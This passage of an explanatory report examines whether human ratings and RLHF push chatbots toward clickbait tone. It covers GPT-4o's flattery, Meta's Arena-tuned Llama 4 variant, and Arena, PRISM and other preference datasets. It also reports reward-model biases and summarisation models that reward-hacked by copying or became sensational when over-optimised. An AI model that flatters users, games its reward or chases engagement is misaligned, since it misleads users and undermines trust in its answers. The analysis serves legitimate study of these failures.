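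The objection to calling this clickbait is that most of the exaggeration was about the user. Clickbait oversells something the reader hasn't seen yet, such as an article or a tip, while a compliment leaves nothing more to read.

The thumbs buttons would also reward praise more than teasers. Praise can earn a thumbs-up immediately, but a teaser gets no credit for the extra message it prompts, just as in standard RLHF, and an irritated user can press thumbs-down. Meta's heart reactions similarly favored warmth but not suspense. A chatbot could, however, increase return visits by leaving people curious. As far as has been reported, return visits affected GPT-4o only through the choice among finished versions of the model.

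Clickbait tends to disappoint its readers, but many users remained attached to GPT-4o. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which the company described as "less effusively agreeable". Users complained about the colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One person, quoted in the article that Low reposted, called the old model "a friend and companion". OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

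These users' positive feedback evidently reflected more than a passing impulse. But they were a small, self-selected group, and others had hated the April version within a day or two. Lasting attachment also doesn't prove that the tone was good for people. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises.

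GPT-4o is good evidence that user signals can amplify a style people enjoy, but weak evidence that the style will be clickbait. Thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices seem to have favoured agreement and praise most.

### OpenAI's stated policy on engagement

The April update broke OpenAI's existing written policy against flattery. In February 2025 the company revised its Model Spec so that future models would act less like "a sponge that doles out praise", The Decoder reported. According to Fortune, the version in force in April said that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

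OpenAI has since extended the policy to cover engagement. It added a section called "No other objectives" on 12 September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that this section commits it to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". On 27 October 2025 the company added a section on real-world ties, which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. It added principles for users under 18 in December.

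OpenAI's commitment is only to avoid pursuing "non-beneficial" engagement, so it can still pursue engagement that helps users. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that the company watches whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That can be true, but in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model of moreish content, a platform can easily mistake one kind of engagement for the other. To apply the commitment, OpenAI would need a measure of benefit that doesn't depend on return visits or session length.

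But the company also has a business interest in increasing usage. In October 2025, a month after the commitment, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" in a memo that Schechner and colleagues reported. OpenAI said it had by then adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too influential. A target for daily users need not conflict with the Model Spec, because people also return to a chatbot that answers well, but it gives the company a reason to interpret an ambiguous rise in usage favourably.

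OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. It acknowledges that training can teach behaviour the document forbids, and says it treats these cases as serious bugs. The commitment on engagement was already six months old when the company had to reduce ChatGPT's teaser endings in March 2026. The Model Spec update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and OpenAI listed no change to the commitment in its summary.

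## Anonymous votes: Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta entered a chatty, emoji-filled version of its new Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous answers. It ranked second, while the plainer version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd a week later. Edwin Chen, whose company sells data to AI developers, says that tuning models for the Arena amounts to optimising for clickbait. The Llama 4 case partly supports his claim, but the Arena's own analyses suggest that voters reward length far more than excitement.

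### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for A or B, declaring a tie, or rejecting both answers as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that visitors cannot judge a model by its reputation, because the website reveals the names only after the vote.

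The Arena opened in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single exchange. They saw both answers but didn't have to read them carefully.

The ranking applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole language models instead of single answers. Each language model gets a strength score, and beating a strong opponent raises that score more than beating a weak one. Developers can use the votes to choose between versions of a model before release, or train on conversations from the site.

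### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the Arena, suspected that style was part of the reason. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds style to the calculation that produces the ranking:

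> log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + (style coefficient × style difference)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The last term appears once for each of four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers divided by their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled the differences to make the coefficients comparable. The calculation estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together, so it can attribute to length some wins that would otherwise have raised a model's strength.

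In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the answers' tone, which a Google model sorted into five categories.

| Feature | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
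| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual with such rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's would win about 56% of the time. The preference for teasers in the earlier example was about as strong. A reward model that learned a preference of this size could, at a β of 0.1, multiply the odds of the favoured style by about 12.

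Formatting had much less effect. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Emojis had practically no effect once LMSYS controlled for the other features.

The effect of tone is harder to estimate. Very positive answers ("extremely enthusiastic, excited", in the classifier's instructions) beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time. These raw figures don't account for length or the strength of the models, so they probably overstate the effect. The coefficients look tiny by comparison, but they may understate it, because going from neutral to very positive is a change of more than one unit. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because some people ask the chatbot to insult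 them.

A sample answer that LMArena published with the analysis shows the very positive tone. Someone asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The chatbot praised "a very specific and delightful question", added emojis of a film camera and a dog, then wrote, "The answer is... James Dean!" Several paragraphs about Dean and his dog follow. The praise resembles GPT-4o's flattery. The dots create a moment of suspense, but the answer comes in the same sentence. An answer like this would score as long and very positive without containing a curiosity gap, and neither analysis counted curiosity gaps or teasers.

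Style control changed some ranks considerably in 2024:

| Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The coefficients are averages, so the effect on a particular model can differ. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when LMSYS adjusted for length alone, but to 8th when it adjusted for formatting alone.

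LMSYS warns that these are observational results. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and style control would then take away credit the model deserves. An experiment could test this by showing people the same content at different lengths, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials. Strong preferences for length and formatting also appear outside the Arena. Scale AI, another data company, reports them in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard that occasionally asks people to compare two answers during ordinary use.

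### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two new models on 5 April. It advertised the larger, Maverick, with a score of 1417 on LMArena, as the Arena was then called, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that the public could not download. Meta's fine print described this version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

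After questions from users, LMArena published more than 2,000 of this version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* says users soon noticed that the released model did not write in this expressive, emoji-filled style. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, called the Arena version's character "juvenile" and the released model's tone reasonable.

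Surge AI, Chen's company, gives the example of a user who asked the Arena version "what time is it?" and got several bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Surge AI calls this a way to avoid answering. But a chatbot without access to a clock can't know the time, so the reply was more padded than evasive.

With style control, the Arena version fell from second to fifth place. It also lost ground when Chen and colleagues adjusted for tone and emojis as well. The released model entered the Arena a few days later and was 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautions that scores on the leaderboard often differ only marginally, so a gap of 30 places can exaggerate the difference between models. Even so, style control leaves most of that gap unexplained. The rest probably came from something that style control doesn't measure, perhaps a chattier manner or better content.

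LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena's rules had not explicitly forbidden such entries, and it promised stricter policies. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* quotes its acknowledgment that "style and model response tone was an important factor". Meta's spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the entry was "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena", which leaves open whether Meta had optimized it for the Arena.

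Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more direct in a podcast that Willison (2025) quoted. He said his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He offered this as a reason to be careful with benchmarks.

### What Meta may have done with preferences

Zuckerberg's remark confirms that the tuning was deliberate but doesn't explain how Meta did it. According to its announcement, Meta trained the released Maverick with a light round of imitation, then reinforcement learning that concentrated on difficult prompts, and finally a light round of direct preference optimization. Meta has not published how it made the Arena version. It could have trained that version on Arena votes or on its own annotators' preferences, but a system prompt with instructions to use a lively tone could also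 have produced much of the change. Meta denied having trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets, but that doesn't settle whether it used people's preferences.

Votes could also have influenced the result without being used in training. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the month before the release. A company that tests that many variants and publishes only the best score gains in two ways. One is luck, because the winner's early score tends to be too high. Arena, as the platform is now called, estimated in its reply to the paper that this gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale, that means winning 51.6% of contests against an equal model instead of 50%, and the gain disappears as new votes come in.

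The other gain comes from real differences between the variants. If visitors prefer chattier variants, more votes will only confirm that preference. Arena argues that any larger boost must come from "substantial model improvements", but that is true only if a more popular tone counts as an improvement. LMArena said openly, in a post quoted by The Logic, that such tests help developers find "which variant our community likes best".

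Singh and colleagues also tested training on data from the Arena. When they raised its share of the training mix from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts resembling those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that a language model judges the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have preferred them. The objection is fair. The win rates also leave open whether the model had learned to answer such prompts better or to imitate a popular style. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

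### The tabloid comparison

The harshest criticism of the Arena comes from Surge AI, which compares trusting the leaderboard to buying supermarket tabloids and pretending they are scientific journals. The company argues that unpaid visitors skim answers for two seconds and click on whatever looks impressive, so a developer can climb the ranking with long answers, bold headings and emojis even if the facts are wrong. In December 2025, its CEO, Edwin Chen, called optimising for LMArena "basically optimizing for clickbait", according to Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025).

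Surge AI backs this up with examples. In one, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, as the losing answer had more or less explained. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

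The Arena's safeguard against odd voters wouldn't have caught these mistakes. Chiang and colleagues describe a statistical test that compares a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. It helps against manipulation because it can expose someone who votes very differently from everyone else, but it won't catch an error that most visitors share.

Surge AI has a commercial interest here, because it sells expert annotation and evaluation to AI companies, and free votes from the public compete with that product. Its revenue exceeds a billion dollars, according to Lenny's Podcast's *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*. This interest doesn't undermine the cake pan example, but it is a reason to be careful with the 52% figure. Random votes between two answers would disagree with Surge AI about half the time, so the figure, taken at face value,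 would mean that the votes are worthless. The figure depends heavily on how the company chose the votes and counted ties.

Other evidence suggests that the votes contain information about quality. Chiang and colleagues found that they agreed well with experts' judgements. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, found in a draft from December 2025 that votes were strongly associated with models' performance on benchmarks, while differences in taste between visitors mostly concerned style. Caoui estimates that greater intelligence accounts for 61% of what the average user has gained from better models, and for 71% in coding. Both findings are about averages over many votes, so visitors could still miss many errors in single answers, particularly errors that take effort to check.

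The tabloid comparison fits best for visitors who skim, since they judge an answer by its surface, much as a shopper judges a front page. It fits less well if clickbait means a curiosity gap. The cake-pan answer was confident and wrong, but it withheld nothing. Counting the teasers in the 2,000 published Llama 4 contests would be a simple way to find out whether visitors mind them.

### The Arena in 2026

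The platform changed its name from LMArena to Arena on 28 January 2026 and claims more than 5 million users, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026). Developers still care about their rank and have continued to test unreleased models there. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 under the codename "summit", according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*.

In response to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after the release. It did not adopt their proposal to make developers publish every variant's score. The article on sentiment control on Arena's current website still says, as it did in April 2025, that the adjustment will come to all categories "soon".

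Such adjustments reduce the reward for padding an answer, but only on the leaderboard. A developer who trains on the votes without a similar correction will still teach the model that longer answers are better. Style control also adjusts only for the features it measures. If visitors liked teasers, a model that wrote them would still get the full benefit in its score.

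## What paid raters reward: the PRISM ratings and other preference data

People recruited to judge chatbot answers mostly reward long, well-organised answers that address the question. Most of these raters were taking part in a study or an annotation project, unlike the visitors who vote on the Arena. In the most detailed analysis, cheerful wording and compliments made almost no difference, and in two large collections of judgements, people tended to prefer answers without jokes or slang. None of this research has counted teasers, so it tests only part of clickbait tone.

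### Comparing answers to the same prompt

PRISM is a public collection of ratings that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues gathered in late 2023 from crowdworkers in 35 countries. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses the ratings that 1,396 of these people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Participants first said how important they found qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then held up to seven conversations, some about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100.

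A simple average over all these scores would be misleading. Some people score generously, and some questions invite both long answers and high scores. Chen and colleagues therefore compared only answers to the same prompt by the same person:

> rating = level of the conversation + effects of the text features + effect of the model + effect of the position on the screen + remainder

If one participant gives four answers 80, 70, 60 and 50 points and another gives 50, 40, 30 and 20, the best answer is 15 points above the average in both conversations. The first term removes the difference in generosity. The term for the model removes each model's general advantage, so higher ratings aren't attributed to a feature just because it is common in a good model's answers.

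The researchers measured twelve features of the text. Seven were rough stand-ins for qualities in the survey, and the survey did not cover the other five. The table shows how many points the rating changed when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answers to that prompt.

| Feature | In the survey? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes | +3.69 |
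| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater's self-description | Yes | +0.83 |
| Phrases that mark different viewpoints | Yes | +0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | No | +0.19 |
| Praise or validation ("great question") | No | +0.09 |
| Words of caution | Yes | +0.05 |
| Varied vocabulary | Yes | −0.07 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Yes | −0.51 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

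The best and worst answers in a conversation were typically 52 points apart, so even the effect of length is moderate. Chen and colleagues report standard errors of 0.19 to 0.31 points for the larger effects. If the standard error for positive sentiment is similar, its true effect could easily be zero, since the estimate is only 0.19 points.

The five features that the survey left out explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than the seven it covered. This doesn't show that people care more about length than about facts, because the stand-in for "factual and informative" only counts numbers and capitalised words. That count had almost no connection with how factual the participants themselves found an answer, while length had a clearer connection. Participants may have taken length as a sign of substance, or the longer answers may have had more substance.

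The second explanation is quite plausible, because the median answer had only 57 words. At that length, a few more sentences often help, and participants asked for more detail much more often than for brevity. The result is weak evidence about whether people would prefer 800 words to 400, a more typical choice with 2026 chatbots.

The effect of length was also smaller in the comparisons most like those used in RLHF. Later in a conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, as annotators often do when developers collect training data. In these comparisons, an answer one standard deviation longer scored only 1.84 points higher. The weights from the opening messages correctly predicted the preferred answer in only 54.8% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

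### Tone in the PRISM ratings

Positive sentiment and praise, the features most directly related to tone, had tiny effects on ratings. Many ChatGPT users apparently liked GPT-4o's compliments, but phrases such as "great question" or "you are right" had almost no benefit in PRISM. The analysis also found no sign of a group of people who consistently rewarded such phrases. Preferences about length, however, varied considerably between participants. If those preferences follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants would have preferred shorter answers.

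However, positive sentiment is an imperfect measure of emotional charge, because alarming answers score as negative and gushing ones as positive. If raters preferred both to neutral answers, the two effects could cancel out. At Upworthy, negative words rather than positive ones attracted clicks.

Chen and colleagues did not measure superlatives, exclamation marks or curiosity gaps. But PRISM contains accidental cliffhangers, because a length limit cut off about 13% of the answers mid-sentence. The coherence measure counts this as a defect, along with repetition and invented continuations of the dialogue, which were much rarer. Coherence raised the ratings, so participants probably marked down answers that broke off. That would contrast with Nextdoor, where an unfinished subject line may have helped get clicks.

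Unlike a cut-off answer, a teaser usually follows a complete sentence and promises something extra, so raters might not notice that anything is missing. Anyone could search the public PRISM answers for teasers, although 2023 models limited to such short answers may have written very few.

### Disagreements about informal wording

A researcher who tests only twelve features chosen in advance can miss others. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to find the features in seven collections of human and other preferences. For every pair of answers, they converted each one into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few recurring contrasts. It used about four contrasts for each pair,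 out of 32 available per collection.

A language model described each contrast, for example "uses emojis", and another checked the description on 300 further pairs. The researchers then calculated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because correctness might decide those comparisons.

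To compare the collections directly, they also had a language model judge 10,000 pairs from each for a shared set of features. One of these was an "informal, expressive tone (jokes, exclamations, emojis)", which is closer to clickbait than anything in the PRISM analysis. This tone strongly increased an answer's chance of winning on the Arena but decreased it in PRISM, where it had the largest effect of all the shared features.

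The table combines results from both parts of the study. It shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, where Movva and colleagues report it.

| Collection | Wording that helped | Wording that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | Informal, expressive tone; headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusals (−31) |
| Reddit upvotes | Anecdotes and encouragement instead of guidance (+10); unqualified answers (+8); slang (+7) | – |
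| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Informal, expressive tone; definitive opinions (−8) |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers | Direct advice instead of questions (+7) | Flippant jokes; uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
| Community Alignment, a collection on differing values | Optimistic framing (+12) | Critical stance; paragraphs instead of bullet points (−48) |

Preferences on Reddit and the Arena, where people react voluntarily, tend to run opposite to those in the three collections made with recruited annotators. People may be more serious when judging is their job, but the collections also differ in subject. PRISM's participants often asked about topics such as abortion and religion, where a joke or a string of emojis would be out of place, while Reddit's voters were judging comments in a forum where banter is normal.

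The two analyses of PRISM don't quite match either, since one found a strong dislike of informal tone and the other found almost no effect of positive sentiment. This may be entirely because an answer can be warm without being informal. Movva and colleagues also compared only the highest- and lowest-rated answers and didn't adjust for which model wrote them. If the weaker models of 2023 wrote more casually, their other faults would make informality look worse than it was. A similar problem affects the Arena result. The Arena's own analysis, which adjusted for the strength of the models, found that emojis had practically no effect.

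Movva and colleagues also note that a collection can measure a preference for something only if its paired answers differ in it. The features they highlight do not include teasers or curiosity gaps, but with only 32 contrasts for a whole collection, the program could easily have missed a rare closing line such as a teaser. In HH-RLHF, the features captured only 30% of what a full reward model could predict beyond chance, so many of the annotators' reasons remain unknown.

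### Confident answers

Raters seem to reward confidence more reliably than excitement. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points, and on Reddit unqualified answers gained 8. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, a 2024 study by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo that Chen and colleagues cite, found that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are. Overstated certainty is a form of exaggerated promise, so it is probably the part of clickbait tone that recruited raters reward most reliably. The egg answer's "Six minutes. That's it." shows some of this overstated certainty.

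Even this preference depends on the subject. PRISM's participants disliked definitive opinions, but they disliked it even more when a model declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic, which lowered its rating by 14 points. They evidently wanted the model to engage with the question and present more than one side.

The evidence from recruited raters therefore mostly counts against the first link, the idea that people's judgements favour clickbait. These raters like completeness and structure and dislike evasion, and a teaser that visibly withholds part of the answer would be both incomplete and evasive. The Arena and Reddit results show that other audiences can favour a livelier tone. Many developers mix data from several sources, so they may train on both preferences at once.

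### What reward models learn from the ratings

A reward model trained on ratings can pick up features that did not cause people's choices, as the Meta reward model did when it learned to favour goodbyes. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to score the topic lower even where it is relevant. It could also learn to score answers with exclamation marks higher if the more helpful answers happened to contain them.

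Models trained to imitate human preferences do learn the clear ones. Chen and colleagues cite work by Prasann Singhal and colleagues (2024) as part of the evidence that these models favour longer answers. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the votes of Arena users, who dislike refusals. It was right only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. The researchers then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed the dislike most strongly and trained a new reward model, which scored 46.2% with no loss in other areas. A developer could treat teasers the same way if the data contained enough of them to find.

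Emotional wording is a harder case. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten publicly available reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, including word fragments and symbols. Such an exhaustive search can reveal preferences nobody thought to look for.

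When the question asked for something great, words with positive associations scored higher, and the reward models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. One model scored "LOVE", "felicity" and "love" highest, while another from the same developer put "freedom" first. Positive words are also better answers to that question, and when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. A general preference for positive words would not have reversed like this, so the scores depended at least partly on whether a word suited the question.

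The same word also appears in the printed rankings with and without capitals, which allows a small check on the effect of emphasis. The last column gives the preference probability for each score gap, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Reward model | Capitals | Lower case | Implied preference for capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Gemma 2 | LOVE, 4.56 | love, 4.34 | 55% |
| Built on Gemma 2 | WONDER, 4.03 | wonder, 4.09 | 48% |
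| Built on Llama 3.2 | LOVE, 3.25 | love, 2.28 | 73% |

Three pairs from two models are far too few to establish that the models favor capitals, and a single word is too short to contain a cliffhanger. Still, the gap for "LOVE" in the Llama-based model is large, given that capitalizing a word adds no information. Raters judge whole answers, so it would be surprising if they had taught the model this directly.

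Christian and colleagues found signs that some of reward models' preferences don't come from raters. Reward models built on the same underlying language model ranked words more similarly, even after accounting for their position on a public leaderboard. Most also scored common words higher, and for some questions this held after accounting for the words' emotional associations. The researchers suspect that patterns learned in pretraining carry over into the reward. If so, a reward model could favour a phrase because it is common on the web, whether or not any rater liked it.

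Comparing a reward model before and after training on the ratings helps separate such inherited preferences from newly learned ones. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs and two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier version was trained on other data, including comparisons of summaries, and the later one was also trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended goals. The researchers called the others, including eloquence and positive sentiment, "spoiler" features because a model might learn to reward them by accident.

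Before the reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, it scored an eloquent answer 1.40 points higher than a comparable one without eloquence. After training, the difference was 0.81 points, while the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. Training the model on the annotators' choices thus reduced the reward it already gave to eloquence. Positive sentiment remained among the most strongly rewarded features.

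Revel and colleagues then tested tone more directly. They had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning, and checked how often the reward model stopped scoring the human-preferred answer higher. The odds of this rose by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred answer became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected answer became more positive. Changes in eloquence had no clear effect.

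These shifts are small. If 10% of pairs would have reversed anyway, a factor of 1.13 raises the share to about 11%. Repeated optimisation can enlarge a small advantage, but this advantage is for positive tone in general, which includes ordinary politeness. The later reward model also disagreed with the annotators on 26% of all pairs, many of which contained two very similar answers, so it was a rather imprecise way to learn any subtle preference.

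The second link, from ratings to reward model, is therefore well supported for strong preferences, such as those for longer responses and against refusals. The measured effects for emotional or emphatic wording are modest, and some of them probably did not come from the raters.

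## Annotators with written guidelines, and how tuned models write

Developers can limit the influence of raters' passing tastes by giving annotators written guidelines on what makes a good answer and checking that they follow them. Two OpenAI projects on summarising text, from 2019 and 2020, show how much difference this supervision makes. In the 2020 project, annotators marked down summaries that left out a key point, which penalises the curiosity gap that clickbait relies on. Later studies that compare models before and after tuning mostly find that tuned models write in a formal, noun-heavy style, which is not much like clickbait.

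### Copied summaries in 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers working for Scale AI chose the best of four summaries each time. The instructions for Reddit posts, only a few lines long, called for a useful summary that stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and warned against including information that was not in the post. The researchers also supplied about 100 of their own comparisons as examples.

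After training on 60,000 judgements, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. But they liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the model's summaries.

Copying kept the summaries mostly accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries, they found 26 accurate, compared with 6 from the model before this training. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers simply looked for a summary's sentences in the source, because that is quicker than judging the summary. If so, the copying was a form of reward hacking, though it made the writing duller rather than more like clickbait.

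In another part of the project, the researchers instructed labellers to read excerpts from novels and pick the most "positive and happy" continuation. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the untrained one 88% of the time. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to a police counter. The untrained model continued with "Hello, can I help you?", while the trained model had the constable stand up and smile, obviously pleased to see them.

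A programming error showed how thoroughly a model can absorb guidelines. The error reversed the reward, so the model learned to write whatever labellers would like least. Labellers had been told to reject sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. Written guidelines can therefore steer a model towards or away from emotional writing, and they protect against clickbait only if they require something incompatible with it.

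### Closer supervision in 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with larger models and much stricter supervision of labellers. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few labellers, then drafted detailed instructions. New labellers went through paid training, where they sometimes learned straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

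The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness and style. Good style meant matching the style of the original post, so a lively summary of a plain post would not have earned extra credit. Labellers also had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might overlook, and would presumably have exposed a curiosity gap too.

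The table compares the two projects on Reddit posts.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's task | Choose the best of four | Choose the better of two |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 50% |
| Labellers agree with researchers | 38% or 46% | 77% |
| Researchers agree with each other | About 60% | 73% |
| Model's summary beats the human-written one | 96% | About 70% |

Ziegler and colleagues give 46% in their text and 38% in their table. The two projects' agreement rates are not directly comparable, because agreeing on the best of four summaries is harder than agreeing on the better of two. But in 2019 the labellers agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other, while in 2020 they agreed with them just as often. The 77% comes from summaries by one model, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% for the whole training set.

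The last row shows that a high preference score can be misleading, since the flawed project has the better one. Part of the difference may come from the human-written summaries, because the 2020 project left out very short ones, which were often poor. The 2020 result is still more convincing, because its labellers were judging what the researchers wanted them to judge. The mode's summaries were longer, which explained some of their advantage, but the largest model still won about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. Labellers also rated its summaries higher for accuracy, coherence and especially coverage (how much of the important information they contained).

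A summary that creates a curiosity gap withholds information, which reduces its coverage. When the labellers judged summaries of news articles, they preferred an article's first three sentences to the "highlights" that the news site had written. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which this preference was strong. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, often because the site had written them for people who had already seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that was not in the article.

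This is good evidence that trained annotators penalise omissions, but they are most likely to do so when judging summaries, because a summary is meant to convey information and they can check it against the full text. An annotator reading a chatbot's advice on boiling eggs has no such text and may not know that a tip about cold water is missing.

### What happened when training went too far

Sensational writing did appear in the 2020 project, but only when the researchers deliberately overtrained their models. To test how far they could trust an earlier version of their reward model, they trained a series of models with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Light training improved the summaries. Heavier training produced summaries that the labellers liked less and less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. The most extreme model had a KL divergence of 250 from its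 starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models.

One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised summary described a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, then added a row of question marks, some swearing and "pls". Most of the printed examples follow this template. In one, a landlord "stubbornly" delays repairing a fridge. In another, the summary describes a girlfriend who is secretive on social networks as "obsessively snooping".

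These summaries are far more emotional than the posts warrant, so they have part of a clickbait tone. But they cram in too much to create a curiosity gap, and Stiennon and colleagues say they still reflect the rough gist of the posts. The model wrote the opposite of what the labellers wanted because the weak KL penalty had let it drift away from the kind of text where the reward model was reliable.

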